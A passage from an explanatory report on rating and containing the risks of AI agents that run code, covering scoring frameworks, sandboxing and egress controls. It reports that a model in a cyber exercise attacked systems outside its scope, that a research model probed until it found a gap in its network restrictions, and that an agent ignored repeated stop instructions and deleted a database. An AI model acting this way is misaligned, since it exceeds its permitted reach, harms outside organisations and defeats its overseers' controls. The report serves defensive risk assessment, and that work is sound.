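The evidence for the later view is fairly strong. Mythos 5's written reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence without the history of the task. Researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger clues that its surroundings were real.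 The clues made it more likely to write that the target might be real but did not noticeably change what it did. But when one line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route.

Anthropic also tested reminders about scope. When a message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task was the last thing in the prompt, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When the model had taken three more turns after the message, it stopped in only 40%. This suggests that an instruction can become less effective as an agent keeps working, even if the text is still in the model's context. The result is relevant to Lemkin's eleven instructions to the Replit agent, but it doesn't explain what happened there, because the model and task were different.

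The July explanation still matters for an assessment because Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A working network block would have made the models' reasoning much less important. In a sealed exercise, a model is right to believe that it should attack everything it can contact, but the misconfiguration made that belief dangerous. An assessor could have exposed the problem by asking who had tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, and whether Anthropic or its supplier was responsible for that test. The package also raises the scope question of which other systems later run the agent's output, since fifteen systems with no part in the exercise ran the package within an hour.

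Open connections of this kind have occurred in more than one supplier's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found various other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A sandbox that fails to start belongs in the same category.

OpenAI had a related incident on 20 September 2026. A research model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no live access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the model wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. The model later found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

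This case was also overreach, since the agent kept looking for a route after the block had worked. But its attempts succeeded because the environment was broken. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had relied on two testable assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

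OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept some services connected after the earlier escape in July, for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in these services, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave some limited form of internet access. This is good evidence for including the dashed edges on a reach graph.

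### Quieter failures

People eventually notice a deleted database or a break-in at another company. Other failures look like successful runs, so an organisation may not notice them for months.

**Runaway cost.** An agent that cannot finish a task may keep trying. Because the model rereads a longer prompt at each step, the cost can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens, the fragments of words by which suppliers measure and bill text. Without any shortcuts, the model will have read

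*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens after *n* steps. At 2,000 tokens a step, 50 steps come to about 2.6 million tokens and 500 steps to about 250 million, so ten times as many steps cost nearly a hundred times as much. In practice, suppliers charge less for text the model has recently processed, and many agents summarise old material to keep the prompt short. These measures slow the growth but do not end the run. The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, which gives an idea of how long an agent can continue when nobody stops it.

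An agent's use of resources may harm other people. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries. Each query is permitted and harmless by itself, but together they make the database slow or unresponsive for other people who depend on it. The assessor needs to know what limits the number of steps, running time and spending of a single run, and whether anything other than the agent enforces those limits.

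**Code can run without error and still give wrong results.** Suppose a company has a table of 1,000 orders worth £500,000 in total, and an agent needs to chart sales by region. The regions are in a second table, which lists customers. Customers who have moved appear there twice, and they placed 60 of the orders, worth £30,000. When the agent's program joins the two tables, it matches each of those orders with both entries. The result has 1,060 rows and a total of £530,000, which is 6% too high. The program runs exactly as written, and the chart looks convincing.

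The early sign is that 1,000 orders have become 1,060 rows, but only someone who checks the row count will see it. A conventional program could contain the same mistake, but its developers would probably find it eventually, because people use it every month and compare its figures with others. An agent's program may run once, and the person who asked for the chart may not know that a program was involved. If a colleague copies the total into a forecast, the forecast will be wrong too, without any further action by the agent.

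An assessor should ask which decisions depend on the output and what independent figure it could be checked against. Keeping the program with the result helps a reviewer find errors such as a faulty join. An outsider can also cause such errors deliberately, for example through an uploaded file that leads the agent to omit some rows, so a wrong total alone does not show whether the cause was a mistake or manipulation.

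**Insecure code left in place.** An agent asked to share some figures with a department might set up a small web page that shows them. If the user didn't mention a login, the agent may not add one. The page will still pass every test the user thinks of, and it may still be running a year later. As @IT notes, agents also read settings files that contain secrets, such as passwords, and these can end up in the code they write or in logs. If a script contains a password, the organisation has to change the password as well as delete the script, because somebody may already have copied it.

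This kind of failure causes harm only after the agent's run, when an outsider finds the page or the password. Investigators may then have no reason to connect the harm with an agent. An assessor would find the danger by asking the scope question about what survives a run, provided they count the programs people keep and reuse as well as files left in the sandbox.

### Why these cases give no rates

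The rate of unauthorised access in Anthropic's July review is almost no guide to how often an agent in an office will break into another company. The review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without their usual safeguards. Four of the six runs repeated the same exercise against the same real company, so they were not independent events. The search had also missed some of the transcripts with internet access.

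The larger search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and in most of them the models may have had no way to reach the internet. Dividing the four incidents by that number would therefore give a rate that depends on how broadly Anthropic searched. The search found no other cases of similar severity, which is still useful evidence about Anthropic's own tests, to the extent that the search could detect such cases.

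Public lists are even more selective. An incident appears on one only if somebody notices it, connects it with an agent and publishes it. A founder will notice a lost database, but a finance department may never find out that a total is 6% too high, so lists probably contain too many spectacular failures. Large developers also have records that other organisations lack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could conduct a search on that scale, and Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January.

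Incidents are much better evidence of what is possible. Each one shows that a certain kind of path can lead from an agent to harm, and an assessor can check whether the proposed agent's reach graph contains the same path. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping a risk on the organisation's register only if academic research or an industry case supports it. This keeps the register manageable, but it would exclude new kinds of failure. For example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope, and its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. A path on the reach graph that leads to something valuable should stay on the register even if nobody has reported an agent taking it.

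The table below lists what an assessor can look for in each failure mode, with agent failure divided into its different forms.

| Failure mode | Early sign | Worst plausible harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent failure: plain error** | A command covers more than the task needs, such as a parent folder or a live system | Loss of live data along with every backup the same account can delete | Good if a separate account holds recent backups, otherwise poor |
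| **Agent failure: overreach** | The agent keeps trying after a block, or switches to a route nobody provided | A break-in at another organisation | Poor, because the damage is in systems that somebody else controls |
| **Agent failure: runaway cost** | Steps, queries or spending rise while the task makes no progress | A very large bill, or a shared system that stops working for everyone | The service usually recovers once the run stops, but the money is spent |
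| **Agent failure: wrong result** | Row counts or totals do not match the source | A major decision based on false figures | The figures are easy to correct, but the decision may not be |
| **Agent failure: insecure code left in place** | A new web page, scheduled job or stored password remains after the run | A later break-in that nobody connects with the agent | Good until somebody exploits it, then poor |
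| **Outside manipulation** | The agent opens credentials or contacts an address unrelated to the task | Theft of customer records and of keys that open further systems | The organisation can replace keys but cannot recall leaked data |
| **Broken tool or environment** | A connection that should fail succeeds | Any of the harms above, in a run that nobody watches because they think it is sealed off | Depends on what the code reached before somebody noticed |

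## Rating the risk

Mapping an agent's reach and failure modes usually produces a longer list of possible harms than anyone can deal with at once. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which Khoo and colleagues introduced in December 2025, sets out a full method for deciding which harms need safeguards. It comes from GovTech, a Singapore government agency, and is not a law. GovTech's Responsible AI team developed it with feedback from Singapore's digital ministry and cyber security agency, according to the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* website. IMDA's national guidance refers readers to the framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

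### From capabilities to controls

A team first declares what its agent can do by itself. The framework lists 13 capabilities, including planning, internet search, file and data management, and code execution. Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities over tools because many tools allow the same action, and one tool may allow many actions. Each declared capability adds risks from the organisation's standing risk register. Every agent also gets the risks from its components, such as the model, and from its design, such as its accounts and logging.

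The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact ranges from minimal to catastrophic and depends on the field, the agent's purpose, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends on how easily the failure could happen again and how much access an attacker would need. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and a risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant" and needs controls. Teams must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems.

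Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Searches the web and writes reports | Builds simple web apps for people who can't program, and puts them on a test server |
| **Declares code execution** | No | Yes |
| **Minimum scores** | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
| **Applicable risks** | 38 | 48 |
| **Relevant risks** | 10 | 25 |
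| **Controls** | 17 | Many more, with no total given |
| **Sample risk** | Prompt injection from a website: impact 4, likelihood 5 | Deleting files or database tables: impact 3, likelihood 4 |

Deletion scores only 3 for impact because the coding agent's apps never go into live use. It scores 4 for likelihood because Replit's agent had already deleted a database. The same deletion on a live system would deserve a higher impact score, so a team can't copy scores from somebody else's assessment.

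The jump from 10 relevant risks to 25 doesn't measure how much danger code execution adds, because the coding agent has seven declared capabilities to the research agent's three, and its company set a lower minimum for likelihood. The totals also don't quite match the appendices. The register contains 46 risks, but 48 supposedly apply to the coding agent, and the detailed scores mark nine of the research agent's risks as relevant, not ten. The examples show how the method works, but Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it empirically.

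GovTech has also automated part of the work. *ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, describes a tool in which a language model proposes scores and gives reasons, and people then edit them. In a small internal pilot, every participant said the tool at least halved the time an assessment took, and they rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The accuracy ratings reflect whether the scores looked right to participants, and nobody has compared the scores with what later went wrong.

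### What the register lists under code execution

The register has two risks under code execution. The agent may produce or run poor or ineffective code, such as a program that gives wrong results or overloads a server. It may also produce or run vulnerable or malicious code, whether the model wrote that code or took it from somewhere else. The main controls for these risks are:

| Control | Level |
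|---|---|
| Run the agent's code only in an isolated environment, with the network blocked by default | 0 |
| Review all code the agent generates before it runs | 0 |
| Check the code with static analysers, which look for flaws without running it | 0 |
| Keep a list of commands the agent may not run | 0 |
| Scan for known vulnerabilities and block code with serious ones | 0 |
| Monitor the code's running time and memory use | 1 |
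| Withhold write access unless the agent strictly needs it | 1 |
| Require a person's approval for destructive changes to databases, tables or files | 1 |

LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a copy of the register with longer descriptions, specifies that the review in the second row is a mandatory review by people and covers scripts, configuration files and sequences of commands. It is doubtful that people can review every program when an agent has many users.

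The levels are debatable too. A list of forbidden commands is compulsory, though NVIDIA warns that attackers commonly get around such lists. Withholding unnecessary write access is only Level 1, yet it limits the damage from both errors and attacks. An organisation that adopts the register could reasonably swap their levels.

A team that reads only the code-execution entries will also miss some of the worst dangers of running code. Deleting files and following instructions hidden in an uploaded file are both listed under file and data management. GovTech Singapore's *What is a Baseline?* places excessive permissions, including those an agent inherits from a shared account, under system design.

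### Catastrophes below the threshold

With both minimums set at 3, only 9 of the 25 possible pairs of scores lead to controls. A moderate problem that scores 3 on both impact and likelihood gets controls, but a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 does not. Under the research agent's stricter minimum for likelihood, a catastrophe with a likelihood of 3 would not get them either.

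The research agent example doesn't show this weakness, because none of the risks in its published scores that drop out for low likelihood has an impact above 3. That is plausible for an agent that only reads the web and writes reports. An agent with a shell and a production password could have several risks with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, and those are the ones an assessment most needs to catch. A simple fix is to require either controls or a named person's written acceptance for every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

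Another problem is that some of the published scores already take safeguards into account. Khoo and colleagues rate one form of injection as unlikely for the research agent because its developers use delimiters, which are markers that separate the system's instructions from the user's text. But delimiters are also the register's Level 0 control for that risk. Once the risk falls below the minimum, the method no longer requires them, and a later developer could remove them without breaking any rule. Scoring the inherent risk first avoids this by keeping the safeguard on the list of conditions for approval.

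### Why the scores can't be multiplied

A scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning it ranks things without showing how far apart they are. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Many organisations nonetheless multiply the likelihood and impact scores. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example in British guidance on aviation safety, where the numbers imply that one kind of hazard is exactly twice as risky as another.

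Suppose a company ranks harms by multiplying their impact and likelihood scores. A harm with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 gets 10 points, and a harm with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 gets 12, so the company deals with the second harm first. But if the first harm is a 2% yearly chance of losing £10 million, and the second a 50% yearly chance of losing £60,000, the average yearly losses are £200,000 and £30,000, so the company has ranked the smaller risk first.

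The ARC method compares each score with its own minimum instead of multiplying scores together. Readers may still be tempted to multiply them, because LatticeFlow AI's copy of IMDA's framework expresses risk as "likelihood × impact". That formula is correct for probabilities and losses but not for scores.

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell gives a priority such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If an impact score of 5 means "£1 million or more", losses of £2 million and £200 million get the same score.

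Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. Suppose, for example, that a small matrix counts a chance of at least 50% as high, and likewise a loss of at least £500,000. It rates a harm "medium" if one of the two is high, and "low" if neither is.

| Harm | Chance | Loss | Rating | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
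| A | 60% | £100,000 | Medium | £60,000 |
| B | 40% | £400,000 | Low | £160,000 |
| C | 10% | £600,000 | Medium | £60,000 |

The matrix ranks B last, although B's average loss is more than twice that of either other harm. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof that picking at random would give a better ranking than the matrix when more likely harms cause smaller losses. Code execution probably fits this pattern, since failed scripts are common and cause little loss, while a stolen database is rare and causes a very large loss.

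People also use the scales inconsistently. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. It also cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently even when they have written guidelines. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports on a review of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice and lists a similar "centering bias" among the known defects. If the minimum score for controls is 3 or 4, a one-point disagreement in the middle of the scale can decide whether a risk gets any.

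Khoo and colleagues' scores for the research agent show how unstable a score can be, though they don't cluster in the middle like this. The risk that nobody could audit a failure has an impact score of 1 in one place and 2 in the other. Neither score reaches the minimum, so the difference is harmless there.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that they seem simple and intuitive and that people recommend them when data are scarce, as they are for agents. An organisation can keep much of that benefit if it attaches numbers to each step of the scale, such as "3 means a 5% to 20% chance in a year", which at least lets two assessors find out what they disagree about.

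### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP publishes a scoring system made for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and Spektion, a security company, still gave that as the current version in mid-2026. AIVSS is voluntary guidance from a community project.

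The system starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for how severe a software vulnerability is, and adds an amount for the agent's powers:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and changing identities. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial safeguards and 0.67 with strong, tested ones.

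In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker infects a company's internal systems through an agent that can run code. CVSS is 9.4 and *F* is 9.0, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52. The final score is 9.9.

Code execution adds surprisingly little to the score. It has no factor of its own and falls under "self-modification", where an agent that can generate or run code scores 1. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, raising that factor from 0 to 1 adds just under half a point. Access to a shell would often raise the score for tools too, but only if the assessor notices it. In its own example, OWASP gives the code-running agent only 0.5 for self-modification, on the grounds that it doesn't write arbitrary code to modify itself. That seems inconsistent with the rubric.

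The safeguard factor causes larger distortions. Since the sum in brackets can't exceed 10, a finding with "strong" safeguards can't score above 6.7, which OWASP calls Medium. A sealed container and a well-tested but narrower safeguard get the same one-third reduction. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report real data.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or use decimals to rank findings within a severity band, because the scores are ordinal. Yet the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal scores. It also compresses the range of scores. In OWASP's ten examples, CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven of the ten are Critical.

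For an impact assessment, the most useful part is the comparison between the original score and the uplift. In one of OWASP's examples, a slow manipulation of an assistant's goals, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since repairing the original flaw would barely help. The system is less suited to deciding whether to approve an agent at all. Spektion describes it as starting from a published vulnerability, and a developer's over-privileged service account isn't one. OWASP's examples show that an assessor can construct a CVSS score for a scenario instead, but the result still doesn't estimate how often the harm will occur.

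### Combinations that are worse than their parts

Scoring each capability separately can also miss harms that require several capabilities together. Khoo and colleagues concede this when discussing residual risk, where they mention "combinatorial risks" from the interaction of two or more capabilities. OWASP recommends that organisations look for interaction effects when they reassess an agent.

The best-known combination is the one researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful injection. Meta's design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", allows an agent to have any two without human approval but requires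 human involvement for all three.

The first proposal for the sales-analysis agent lets it read customer records, open files from suppliers and contact any website. A team might score each of these three abilities as a moderate risk, since finance staff do the same things every day, but the danger comes from one program doing all three without anyone checking.

The agent's Python code can contact any address the network allows, even though nobody gave the agent a search tool. The team might not declare internet access if it relies on the product's description, so it should base the declaration on the reach graph instead.

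The Rule of Two is a quick check for data theft and doesn't cover other harms. For example, the Replit agent needed no hostile content or outside connection to erase a database. A team also can't score every combination of capabilities, because 13 capabilities make 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Rating whole paths on the reach graph, such as "a supplier's file leads the agent to send out customer records", is more practical. Each path gets one estimate of likelihood and one of loss.

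### Expected loss

Those estimates allow an organisation to work with quantities instead of scores. The expected loss in a year is

*p*₁ × *L*₁ + *p*₂ × *L*₂ + … + *p*ₖ × *L*ₖ

where *p* is the chance of each harm in a year and *L* is the loss if it happens. For a harm that may occur several times, *p* is the expected number of occurrences. The harms don't have to be independent for the sum to be correct, but the assessor must not count the same loss twice.

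Expected loss puts a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster on the same scale, and it shows how much a safeguard is worth. A check that costs £5,000 a year is worth adding if it cuts the expected annual loss by £20,000. Cox points out that the categories in a risk matrix can't support this kind of decision.

The probabilities are guesses, but so are likelihood scores, and a stated probability of 2% is easier to challenge than a score of 2. Where the evidence is poor, an assessor can use a range of probabilities and check whether the decision changes between the low and high ends.

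A more serious limitation is that expected loss does not show how large a single loss could be. A certain cost of £200,000 a year and a 2% yearly chance of losing £10 million have the same expected loss, but only the second could suddenly bankrupt a small company. A monetary estimate also omits harm to people whom the organisation never compensates. An assessment should therefore record the worst plausible loss and the number of people affected alongside the expected loss.

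### How much a clean test proves

Testing can replace some of the guesswork, though less than people tend to assume. Suppose each run of an agent fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

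*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean runs, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If each of the 200 finance staff asked the sales-analysis agent five questions a day, it would reach 10,000 runs in ten working days, and a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

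Even this bound depends on conditions that agents often break:

- **The runs must be independent.** Running the same ten questions 30 times each tells the assessor much less than 300 different questions would.
- **The tests must resemble real use.** An attacker doesn't choose files at random but keeps trying until one works, so 300 ordinary price lists say almost nothing about a malicious one.
- **Somebody must be able to recognise a failure.** A run that produces a total 6% too high will count as clean if nobody checks the total.
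- **The system must stay the same.** In March 2026, according to Help Net Security, a version of LiteLLM with a hidden backdoor was available on PyPI for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. Many agent frameworks depend on that package, and no number of clean runs in February would have revealed the danger.

Clean runs are reasonable evidence that frequent, ordinary errors are absent, but they are poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters or attacks. The rating for those risks has to depend mostly on what the code can access.

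### Rating the sales-analysis agent

Every score, probability and sum of money in this example is invented. The company defines an impact of 5 as a loss of £1 million or more, 4 as £100,000 or more, 3 as £10,000 or more and 2 as £1,000 or more. A likelihood of 1 means the harm has a yearly chance below 1%, 2 means 1% or more, 3 means 5% or more, 4 means 20% or more, and 5 means the company expects it at least once a year.

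"Before" is the first proposal, with the developer's service account and open internet access. "After" is the second, with a read-only account, no customer names, no outbound network traffic and a separate workspace for each run. The scores list impact first and likelihood second.

| Harm | Scores before | Expected yearly loss before | Scores after | Expected yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
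| A supplier's file leads the agent to send out customer records | 5, 3 | 5% × £2m = £100,000 | 4, 1 | 0.2% × £500,000 = £1,000 |
| Altered copying script exposes the live database | 5, 2 | 2% × £10m = £200,000 | 5, 1 | 0.01% × £10m = £1,000 |
| Agent overwrites the nightly copy | 2, 5 | 2 times × £2,000 = £4,000 | 2, 1 | 0.5% × £2,000 = £10 |
| Wrong figures lead to a bad decision | 3, 4 | 50% × £60,000 = £30,000 | 3, 4 | 50% × £60,000 = £30,000 |
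| One user's run opens another user's files | 3, 3 | 10% × £50,000 = £5,000 | 3, 1 | 0.2% × £50,000 = £100 |
| **Total** | | **£339,000** | | **£32,110** |

The assessor calculated the 5% in the first row by multiplying a 20% chance that somebody uploads a malicious file during the year by a 25% chance that the agent then follows it. With open internet access, nothing stops the code from sending the records. In the second proposal, the assessor estimates a 4% chance that the data still gets out, perhaps through a spreadsheet that an employee opens, which reduces the overall chance to 0.2%. The loss is also smaller because the copy no longer contains names.

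If the company applied minimums of 3 and 3 to the first proposal, it would require controls for the £5,000 risk in the last row but not for the altered copying script, which has the largest expected loss. The company might still address the script risk by accident, because a new service account deals with several of these harms.

The safeguards cut the expected loss by about 90%. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from wrong figures, which a sandbox can't detect. If an automatic comparison with the official accounts reduced the chance of a bad decision from 50% to 10%, the expected loss would fall by £24,000 a year, and the comparison would be worth buying at any price below that. On the company's scale, the same improvement would move the likelihood from 4 to 3, which doesn't show how much the comparison is worth.

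The 2% for the copying script is the least reliable number in the table because nobody has data on how often an agent would find and change that script. The first proposal's expected loss would be £159,000 if the true figure were 0.2%, and more than £1.1 million if it were 10%. The second proposal is much safer in either case, so the company can choose between them without a better estimate. It would need one if a department asked to keep the old account for convenience and offered to accept the risk.

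## Containment: what to require and how to check it

The low ratings for the second version of the sales-analysis agent depend on its sandbox, network block and read-only account all working. An approver needs to know what each safeguard stops and to have evidence that it is switched on.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox as having two boundaries. The south boundary lies between the agent's code and the computer it runs on, and protects that computer from malware and file deletion. The north boundary lies between the code and all other machines. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other. For example, a virtual machine that holds a production password and has an open internet connection protects its host very well but hardly protects the production database.

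### Files and network

File limits stop code from reading or changing anything outside the folders it needs, but everything inside those folders is still exposed. That includes programs the user later runs outside the sandbox, as was the case with the default profile for Codex. Changes to these programs can be hard to spot. OpenAI points out that Git often ignores the folder that holds a project's installed packages, so an altered program might not appear in the list of modified files.

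File limits may also cover fewer tools than an assessor expects. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so a sandbox rule against reading a folder doesn't stop the agent's own file-reading tool. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, shell commands can read most of the machine, including the files where developers keep login keys, unless the user changes the settings. "The sandbox is on" and "the code cannot read credentials" are therefore separate requirements.

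Egress limits stop code from sending data to unapproved addresses or downloading more code from them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. The design blocks all traffic by default, then allows the agent to reach three destinations: the internal service that looks up addresses, a gateway that checks tool calls, and the model provider. The sandbox for generated code usually gets no outside connection. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

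An allowed address can still receive stolen data if outsiders also use it. GitLab's sandbox has an optional list of recommended domains, with well over 100 entries, and GitLab warns that code could use them to send data out. The list includes Amazon's S3 storage service, where any customer can create a storage area. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox with narrower rules, which can allow particular kinds of request to particular pages. For encrypted traffic, those rules work only if the program trusts a certificate that lets the sandbox read its messages.

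### Accounts and credentials

A separate account keeps the agent's code from inheriting a developer's permissions. The code can still misuse the agent's own permissions, and an employee can still use the agent to do something they could not do themselves. To prevent this misuse by employees, Narasimha proposes a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that a tool acts only if both have permission.

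Some limits are too specific for ordinary permissions. An agent may need to change how many copies of a service are running, but should never reduce the number to zero. In Narasimha's design, the Kubernetes control system itself rejects any request from an agent's account to do this, so the rule holds even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. In the sales-analysis example, the equivalent is a database that rejects all writes from the agent's account, which is safer than relying on a Python function written not to make any.

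Developers can also keep passwords and other credentials out of the environment where the code runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the software that manages the agent from the environment that runs generated code, and keeps credentials out of that environment. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* describes a virtual machine that cannot read the agent's storage or its environment variables, where programs often keep secrets. GitLab's sandbox, by contrast, contains the access tokens that an automated task needs.

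Code that cannot read a password may still be able to send requests to an outside program that uses it. If that program will run any database query it receives, the agent's code can read as much as it could with the password. Hiding the password still prevents anyone from copying it and using it elsewhere after the run, but it protects the data only if the outside program also restricts the queries.

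### Caps, clean-up and undo

Caps on time, memory and spending limit runaway jobs. In Cloudflare's example code, if a command runs for 60 seconds, the system sends a stop signal to it and every process it started, then kills any that are still running five seconds later. Stopping the other processes matters because a program can leave a background job running after it finishes. The example also returns only the last 10,000 characters of output, which limits how much text the model reads.

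A cap on each run does not limit the number of runs, so an agent can still spend a lot of money on one-minute jobs. The organisation also needs a total budget that the gateway or the supplier's billing system enforces. Time caps also do little against quick, destructive commands. In the case Jarmak recounts, the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

How the sandbox enforces a cap matters too. Wang and Zheng's tool counts the memory a program requests, which they consider enough for ordinary faulty code. For a program written to exhaust the machine, they recommend the Linux kernel's resource controls.

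A disposable environment is deleted when a run ends, along with any leftover data, altered settings and hidden programs. Narasimha recommends a fresh one for each session because a shared environment can carry material from one user to another. In Cloudflare's product, every message to the same named agent goes to the same sandbox, so if all 200 finance staff used one named agent, they would share a sandbox. Deleting the environment does not undo changes the code made elsewhere, and it may destroy evidence unless the logs are stored outside it.

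Rollback makes some of those changes reversible. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can keep a program's file changes separate from the originals until somebody accepts or discards them, but it cannot recall a message the program has sent over the network. Narasimha prefers that agents submit changes as proposals to a version-controlled repository, where a person can review each one and reverse it later. For databases, the organisation also needs backups that the agent's account cannot delete, and it should practise restoring them.

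Products also use the word "snapshot" to mean a saved copy of a run's state. OpenAI's toolkit saves this state so that the run can continue in a new container if the old one fails. This protects the agent's work but does not reverse harm the agent has done.

### Logs and the stop control

An agent with write access to its own logs can erase the record of what it did, by mistake or because an attacker tells it to. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs each job in its own small virtual machine and signs a record of every decision about what may leave. The agent cannot reach the record, and an outsider can verify the signatures. The log doesn't stop anything by itself, and it covers only the events it was designed to record, so even a complete list of network connections would not show that a sales total was wrong.

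The log has to connect events to be useful after an incident. Narasimha recommends a single trace that links the user's request to the model's responses, the tool calls, the resulting changes and any approvals. Without those links, investigators may know that the agent's account deleted a table but not whose request led to it.

The stop control also has to be outside the agent. Typing "stop" into the chat only adds an instruction to the prompt, and Replit's agent ignored eleven such instructions. A proper stop control ends every process, closes the network connection and cancels the credentials, whatever the model writes next. It cannot recall data that has already been sent out, and it may miss work the agent has started elsewhere. In the first proposal for the sales-analysis agent, for example, if somebody had stopped the agent in the afternoon, an altered copying script would still have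 run that night.

### What NVIDIA requires and recommends

NVIDIA's AI Red Team published the most specific guidance on which of these controls to require. The guidance is for coding agents and focuses on prompt injection through sources such as project files and responses from outside tools. The team considers three controls mandatory because they block the most serious attacks, including simple techniques it has seen in practice.

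| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good addresses | Mandatory | Stops data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Stops code from planting files that run later or outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Stops changes to hooks, extensions and tool connections, which often run outside the sandbox |
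| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks and tools that a shell-only sandbox misses |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits the damage from a flaw in the kernel |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | One approval should not cover later actions |
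| Supply secrets without exposing them to the agent | Recommended | Reduces what an attacker can steal |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Prevents code and secrets from accumulating |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits and sets out how the rules should combine. An organisation-wide list of forbidden files comes first, and no user can override it. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Administrators can then permit specific exceptions, such as reading one login key. Everything else is blocked unless the user approves that single case. The agent can't change configuration files even with the user's approval. The user has to change them by hand, which is a sensible precaution against alert fatigue.

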